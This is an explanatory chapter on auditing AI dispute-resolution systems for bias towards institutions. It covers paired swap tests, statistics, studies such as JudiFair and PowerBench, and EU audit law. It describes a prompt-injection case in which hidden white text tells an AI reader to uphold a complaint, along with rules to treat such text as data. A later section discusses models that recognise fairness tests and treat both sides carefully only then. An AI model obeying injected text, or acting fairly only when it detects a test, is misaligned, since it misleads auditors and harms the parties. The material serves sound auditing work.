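AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude follows instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude (called operators) and their users, but not from anyone else. In a copyright dispute, the platform is the operator, while the label and the teacher may both be outsiders whose words reach Claude only in a file. The constitution says Claude should be honest and considerate towards such people without representing their interests. It also compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on opposing sides.

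The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask for the same standards in similar situations and warn against bias towards any affected party, whether an individual or an institution. Read literally, the warning covers both deference to institutions and automatic sympathy for individuals.

Both documents tell the model to treat instructions inside a submitted file as information, not commands. If a complaint contains invisible white text telling any AI reader to uphold the complaint, the model should not obey. The text is also evidence of attempted manipulation, so the dispute system should show it to the other side and to a human reviewer. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude to be wary of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency.

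These rules mostly concern who can give the model instructions, not whom it should believe. An official letterhead can make a complaint seem more credible without breaking any rule about instructions, so the operator still has to tell the model what a party's identity may and may not affect.

### When the operator has a stake

The operator that writes those instructions may be a party to the dispute, as when a bank reviews its own fraud flags, or may depend on one side for licences or advertising.

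Developers' rules give users some protection. Anthropic's constitution allows operators to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn it against users' basic interests, for instance by having it deceive them in ways that harm them. The guitar teacher is a user if she argues her case in a chat with Claude, but she may not be if the platform copies her three lines into a file. Her protection shouldn't depend on how the platform designed its form, so a dispute system should treat both parties as if they were users.

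An operator can favour one side without any deception, for example by telling the model, "Where the evidence is unclear, favour our licensed partners." Training on paired cases wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the instruction makes status relevant and the model has also learned to follow its operator. A platform can't fairly promise an impartial decision and apply such a policy in secret, even if it can argue that a private business may choose its own policy. If the model follows the instruction, it should disclose that in its reasons, and if the operator forbids disclosure, it should decline to decide the case.

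The operator also chooses the model. Suppose a bank saves $500 whenever a review upholds one of its fraud flags, and two equally accurate models uphold 52% and 60% of them. Choosing the second model saves the bank $40,000 more per 1,000 disputes, and the reason for the choice wouldn't appear in any instruction. Developers can train a model on pairs of cases in which the same flag comes first from the operator's bank and then from another bank, but that doesn't affect how a bank picks among models.

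An institutional remedy for that could be to have someone with no stake in the disputes, such as an ombudsman or a certified dispute body, select the model, hold its instructions and approve any change to them. A small platform may not be able to afford this, but it could still publish the model's instructions.

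## Testing and auditing for even-handedness

The operator of a dispute system needs to know how its model treats the two sides. An auditor can measure this directly with a paired test, giving the model the same case twice, changing only who the parties are, and comparing the verdicts. Reading the model's explanations is not enough, because they often omit the cue that changed the verdict.

### Building a paired test for disputes

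Real disputes make better test cases than invented ones because they contain the gaps, confusion and irrelevant detail that the model will encounter in use. As with training labels, qualified reviewers who can't see the names should determine the correct answer for each case, not the recorded outcome. Recent cases are safer than old ones, since a model may have been trained on a published decision and memorized who won.

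Suppose a news agency complains that a hiking blogger used one of its photographs, and the blogger produces an invoice for a licence. In the swapped version, a hobby photographer complains that a news agency used her photograph, and the agency produces the same invoice. The photograph, price and dates stay the same. The auditor must drop any case in which the swap changes the law, such as a refund claim that only a private buyer can make.

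This swap changes both parties at once. If the verdicts differ, the model may be giving too much weight to agencies' complaints or too little to individuals' defenses. Two more versions, one with agencies on both sides and one with individuals on both sides, let the auditor separate these effects.

The auditor should also run every version with the parties' statements in both orders, because some models favour whichever side comes first or last. Finally, the auditor should run each file several times unchanged. Some verdicts will still differ, and the auditor should compare the effect of the swap with that variation. Four versions, two orders and three runs make 24 decisions for each case.

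### A worked example

Suppose an audit uses only the two swapped versions of 1,000 cases and runs each version once. In 910 cases, the complaint either succeeds in both versions or fails in both. In 60 cases, the institution wins both times, once as complainant and once as respondent. In the other 30, the individual wins both times. Complaints therefore succeed 3 percentage points more often when an institution makes them, since (60 − 30) / 1,000 = 3%.

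McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, estimates whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 910 cases that didn't change. If status had no effect, the other 90 should split about evenly, like 90 tosses of a coin. With *b* changes one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10.

A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests (*p* ≈ 0.002). The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. On a platform that decides a million similar complaints a year, a 3-point effect would mean that 30,000 more complaints succeed if institutions make them all than if individuals do.

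Suppose the model also changes its verdict in 4% of cases when it reads an identical file twice. About 40 of the 90 changes are then probably noise. Random changes go in each direction about equally often, so the net effect stays at roughly 3 points, but the real changes are nearer 40 towards the institution and 10 away from it. An auditor who reported only that status "affected 9% of verdicts" would exaggerate how often it changed the outcome.

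Repeated runs reduce noise but don't add new cases, so the auditor should combine the runs of each case into one result before testing for a difference. If an auditor instead counted five runs of each version separately and found 300 changes one way and 150 the other, McNemar's statistic would rise from 10 to 50 with no new evidence about other disputes. Measuring a smaller effect requires more cases. With 9% of verdicts changing, about 800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, but a 1-point effect requires about 7,000 pairs.

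### Why equal win rates are the wrong goal

Comparing how often institutions and individuals win is a poor test of even-handedness when one group's complaints are more often valid. Suppose that 90% of companies' complaints are valid and 60% of individuals' are. A perfect system would uphold 90% and 60%. A system that upheld 75% of both would have to reject at least 150 valid complaints in every 1,000 from companies and uphold at least 150 invalid ones in every 1,000 from individuals.

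Comparing error rates is better, but it requires knowing the correct verdicts. In the worked example, each pair of differing verdicts contains exactly one mistake, because the evidence was the same and both verdicts can't be right. But the paired test can't find mistakes in the 910 cases where the verdict didn't change. Suppose the blind reviewers conclude that 500 complaints were valid and 500 were not, and that the model got 100 of the unchanged cases wrong in both versions. The errors might then divide as follows.

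| Who complained | Invalid complaints upheld | Valid complaints rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | 110 of 500 (22%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |
| Individual | 85 of 500 (17%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The model treats sound complaints almost the same whoever files them, but someone who faces a weak complaint is more likely to lose if it comes from an institution. A fix should therefore concentrate on how the model tests weak complaints.

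Even a system with equal error rates will look unequal by another measure. Suppose it upholds 95% of valid complaints and 10% of invalid ones, whoever complains. If 90% of companies' complaints and 60% of individuals' are valid, about 1% of the complaints it upholds for companies will be invalid, compared with nearly 7% for individuals. No adjustment can equalise both measures while the shares of valid complaints differ and the system makes mistakes. The error rates in the table are the better measure for disputes, because a respondent who has done nothing wrong should face the same risk of losing whoever accuses her.

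### JudiFair: changing one fact in a criminal case

In the largest published test of this kind, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a data set called JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal cases. They chose 65 labels, or facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age or the level of the court. They then wrote versions of each case that differed in one label, for a total of 177,100. In one version the defendant might have no savings, and in another a million yuan.

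The researchers left out crimes for which a label is legally relevant. For example, they didn't vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because the law treats officials differently. A test for disputes also needs to leave out cases in which a label is relevant to the decision.

They told 16 models to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, and measured three things. Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when a label changes, averaged over the labels with more weight on those that had more cases. Bias is a shift in one direction. To find it, the researchers estimated

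ln(sentence + 1) = effect of the label + effect of the individual case + error,

which compares each case only with other versions of itself. Unequal inaccuracy, which they call imbalanced inaccuracy, means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's for one group than for another. A model could have one fault without the other. If the real sentence was 150 months for both a man and a woman, and the model gave him 100 and her 200, it would be biased but equally inaccurate for both.

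In the main test, the researchers ran 15 models at a temperature of zero (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The models' inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of about 17%. Part of this inconsistency is noise, because the measure includes answers that would have changed if the model had read the same file again. At a temperature of one, inconsistency ranged from 28% to 84%.

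Bias is harder to attribute to chance. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model, and at the 10% significance level about ten would be expected to show bias by chance. They tested whether each model had more biased results than that, and 14 of the 15 did. Phi 4 had the most, with effects on 39 of the 65 labels. Fourteen models also showed unequal inaccuracy.

Wealth was among the labels that most often affected sentences, and most models were more lenient to the poor. A defendant with no savings got a sentence about 12% shorter from Mistral NeMo and 5% shorter from GLM 4 than one with a million yuan. LFM 7B gave the poorer defendant a sentence about 8% longer. The leniency looks like automatic sympathy, but it could also reflect an inference that a poor thief acted out of need. The judge's savings also affected the sentences several models gave. Those from Gemini Flash 1.5 were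 about 12% longer when the file described the judge as penniless.

Procedural details also affected the sentences. Most of the models that responded to the level of the court gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case, by about 3% with Gemini Flash 1.5 and nearly 10% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial, Mistral NeMo gave sentences about 10% longer, but DeepSeek R1-32B gave slightly shorter ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned that serious cases go to higher courts. A model in a dispute system might similarly treat a frozen account or an "escalated" complaint as evidence that the accusation is true. An auditor could test for this by comparing the model's decisions on the same case with and without the freeze.

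More accurate models tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned more from real judges' habits. Models with noisier answers had fewer detectable biases, which suggests that randomness can hide a real bias as well as create the appearance of one. Neither a model's size nor its release date significantly affected its bias. But no model was close to accurate enough to use as a judge, since the models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months.

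JudiFair covers Chinese criminal sentencing, not disputes between companies and individuals. The accuser is always the state, and no version of a case puts the defendant in the accuser's place. Most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and answered without reasoning, and the newest dates from January 2025. The method can be applied to disputes with companies more easily than the results can. *JustEva* (2025) describes a toolkit that runs the three measures on a user's own data, so a platform could apply them to its own disputes.

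An audit should also test human reviewers, who may be no more even-handed than the automated system. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. A sentence close to the average can still be unfair, because the average would include any bias that most judges share.

### Designs to borrow from PowerBench and Anthropic

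*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) deals more directly with power, but it measures refusals rather than verdicts. It tested 24 models on 576 requests for help. The models refused 3.1% of requests where the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% where the user wanted to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% where the user wanted to take power from someone. Refusals of this last kind of request rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

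The study also varied how much power the user already had, from newcomer to dominant. Models refused powerful users somewhat more often when all three kinds of request were combined, but the effect wasn't detectable within any single kind. This is weak evidence that models are more cautious with powerful users, and it concerns which users they help rather than whose claims they accept.

Its most useful feature for a dispute audit is that it swaps the parties. In one set of tests, the researchers swapped the nationalities of the user and the target and calculated the direction of disagreement, (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*). This runs from −1 to +1, and in the worked example above it is 30/90, or 0.33. They also swapped two neutral countries, where no bias should appear, and found none beyond chance. A dispute audit could do the same with two unknown individuals, where a lopsided result would mean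 something is wrong with the test.

The researchers also separated the effects of the two parties. Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others, mostly because they protected American targets least. Simply swapping the parties would not have shown which side caused the difference.

Averages across models can also be misleading. Each model in PowerBench refused requests in some languages more than in others, but the languages varied from model to model, so the differences largely cancelled out. A platform therefore has to audit the model it uses, since that model could treat users unequally even if language models are neutral on average.

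PowerBench would not test most of what matters in a dispute. None of its requests has a correct answer or two sets of evidence to compare, and a model could help everyone equally while always accepting the larger party's account. Each model answered each request once, with reasoning switched off, and a single model judged the refusals.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approaches the same political topic from opposing sides, for example by asking for an argument for each party's healthcare policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. It separately records whether they acknowledge the other side and whether the tested model refused. On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama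 4 66%.

A dispute audit could grade the model's reasons in the same way. If the blogger loses, she should get as full an answer to her arguments as the agency would have got in her place. McNemar's test on the verdicts would miss a difference in how fully the model answers them.

The grader needs checking too, especially because Anthropic used one of its own models to compare itself with competitors. GPT-5 agreed with that grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Graders can agree often and still apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader could likewise pass a polite ruling that ignores the blogger's invoice.

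The political test also rewards symmetry, which suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. But when the evidence is one-sided, a good ruling should say more for one party than the other. A model would score well on the test even if it gave equally thoughtful reasons for two wrong verdicts.

### Checking a live system

A test before launch covers only the disputes its designers thought of. Once the system is running, the easiest figure to collect is the overturn rate (the share of appeals that succeed) for each type of complainant. This rate is worth collecting, but it can be misleading.

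Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts after complaints by institutions and 10,000 after complaints by individuals, and it is wrong twice as often in the first group. People are more afraid to fight an institution, so they appeal only 10% of the wrong removals in that group, compared with 40% in the other. In both groups, people also appeal 2% of the correct removals, and every appeal is decided correctly.

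| | Institution complained | Individual complained |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 180 | 190 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 36% | 51% |

The platform is twice as likely to be wrong after an institution complains, but someone judging it by its appeals would conclude that it trusts individuals too readily. The appeal figures would be even less reliable if the reviewers also deferred to institutions, because they would count some wrong removals as correct.

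Random audits avoid this problem, as they do for track records, because they include removals that nobody appealed. If reviewers checked 400 removals from each group without knowing the names or the original verdict, they would expect to find about 40 errors in one sample and 20 in the other. That gap of 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6, is enough to show that something is wrong.

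Undisputed cases need extra work because the file usually contains only the complainant's side. A reviewer who reads only the news agency's complaint will probably agree with it. For each sampled case, the platform should ask the complainant for proof and ask the respondent whether she had a licence, making clear that her answer can't make her position worse. Some respondents won't answer, so the review will still miss some errors.

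An auditor can test a dispute system by planting cases whose correct outcomes are known in advance. Arnórsson and colleagues used this method when they uploaded music of known legal status to YouTube. To test for deference to powerful institutions, the auditor would plant pairs of cases, such as the same weak complaint from an established company's account and from a new individual's account. An outside auditor can't lawfully send invented copyright notices in the United States, so it would need the platform's cooperation. The platform can run mock complaints through its system without sending a legal notice or involving a real respondent.

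The auditor should repeat the paired test whenever the operator changes the model, its instructions or the software that hides names. A supplier may update a hosted model without changing the product's name, so the operator should keep using the same version where possible and run a small test regularly even then. A higher accuracy score can't replace these tests, because the more accurate models in JudiFair tended to be more biased. The auditor should also replace some cases each time, in case the old ones are now in the model's training data.

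Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of finding a bias that isn't there, 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A second test on fresh cases will usually expose a false alarm. But the operator shouldn't repeat a failed test until the model passes, so the auditor should set the number of attempts in advance.

### Who can audit

The operator has the best access to the system but the least reason to publish an unwelcome result. European law gives outsiders some powers, mainly over the largest platforms.

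Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with the DSA's duties, which include handling users' complaints in a "non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". An auditor could cite that wording as grounds for a paired test, but Article 37 doesn't require one. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It must later publish the report, but may remove confidential information.

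Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform chooses its auditor. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can keep the job, but a firm that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors or supplying its own secret test cases.

The DSA's transparency rules don't give auditors enough data to test whether platforms defer to powerful complainants. Platforms must report how many notices they received, how many came from trusted flaggers, how many decisions they reversed after internal complaints, and the possible error rate of their automated tools. They don't have to break down reversals or errors by the complainant's size. The Commission's public database of moderation decisions also lacks this breakdown, because a statement of reasons seldom names the complainant.

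Researchers can ask for more under Article 40. A regulator can require a very large platform to give data to researchers it has approved, who must be independent of commercial interests. The data must be for studying systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. A project on wrongful removals after corporate complaints could plausibly qualify. If the platform gave the researchers access to the case files and let them run its model, they could build the paired test themselves.

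The EU's AI Act covers some dispute systems that the DSA doesn't. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The preamble limits the second group to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. A system that drafts binding arbitration awards would therefore normally count as high-risk. A platform's own complaints process probably wouldn't, and it is arguable whether systems used by the DSA's outside dispute bodies would, because those bodies' decisions aren't binding.

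The list also covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so it could apply to a future scheme like Robodebt if that scheme used AI. But its credit scoring entry expressly excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's fraud detection system isn't high-risk under that entry.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses on this list. The whole Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

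When the duties apply, providers will have to examine their data for bias, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act's rules on bias focus on discrimination and fundamental rights. A preference for companies over individuals isn't a typical form of unlawful discrimination, though it could affect the right to a fair hearing. Providers of dispute systems will generally assess their own compliance, with no outside check before the product goes on sale. A customer who wants an independent paired test should therefore write it into the contract.

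### Models that recognise a test

Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a file looks like a test. A model that recognises a fairness test may treat both sides with unusual care, then go back to deferring to the institution in real cases. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a file that looks like a fairness test may prompt the model to consider fairness.

Some test files are easy to recognise as tests. Some of JudiFair's versions add a sentence giving the place of the crime and specifying that this overrides any conflicting description later in the file. Others mention the judge's savings or sexual orientation. Ordinary case files contain neither, so a capable model could easily guess why the information is there.

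The best way to keep the model from recognizing a test is to use real files as they arrive. When a dispute comes in, the software makes a copy with the parties' status swapped and sends it through the same system. Only the verdict on the original takes effect, and the auditor keeps the other for comparison. Because the model receives one version at a time and both come from a genuine dispute, little except clumsy editing could give the copy away. The auditor can check for clumsy editing by asking another model to pick out the copies. The parties should know that the platform uses their files this way, and the copies need the same protection as the originals.

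If the model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can also separate the cases in which it mentions a test from the rest. Suppose complaints succeed 0.5 percentage points more often for institutions when the model mentions a test, and 4 points more often when it doesn't. The 4-point gap is then the better guide to live decisions, although the two groups of cases may differ in other ways. The model may also notice a test without mentioning it. The developer shouldn't train the model to stop mentioning tests, because that could remove the warning without changing the behaviour.

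If the prepared test shows no deference but the live copies show 3 points of deference, either the model detects the test or the prepared cases don't represent its real work. In both situations, a good score on the prepared test doesn't justify keeping the system running.

### An audit specification

If a model passes whenever its test finds no statistically significant effect, a smaller test makes passing easier. With 100 cases, 6 changes towards the institution and 3 away from it give the same 3-point effect as the worked example, but McNemar's statistic is only 1 (*p* ≈ 0.3), so the model would pass. A better rule requires the operator to show that the effect is small, with the whole 95% confidence interval inside a set limit. If the limit is 3 points in either direction, the worked example fails because its interval reaches 4.9 points, and the 100-case test fails because it is too small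 to rule out a large effect.

The limits below are judgements, and a system that can close someone's business account should meet stricter ones. Someone with no stake in the disputes should set the limits before seeing any results.

| When | Sample | Measures | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 2,000 recent disputes with answers from blind reviewers, half of them valid complaints; four combinations of parties, both orders, three runs. Also 300 pairs in which a relevant legal fact changes and the verdict should too | Net effect of status; invalid complaints upheld and valid ones rejected, by type of complainant; changes between identical runs | The interval for the net effect reaches 3 points either way, the interval for a gap in either error rate reaches 5 points, or the model gets more than 5% of the 300 pairs wrong |
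| After any change to the model, instructions or masking | The same set, with 500 disputes replaced by new ones | The same, plus verdicts that differ from the previous version's | The result breaks any launch limit |
| Every month in use | 400 random decisions for each type of complainant, including undisputed ones; 200 swapped copies of live files | Wrong decisions by type of complainant; net effect of status, pooled over the year | Error rates differ by more than 5 points and a second sample confirms it, or the pooled net effect is clearly above 3 points |

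If the system fails a test for even-handedness, people should decide the disputes until the operator has fixed the fault and the model has passed the test on cases it hasn't seen before.
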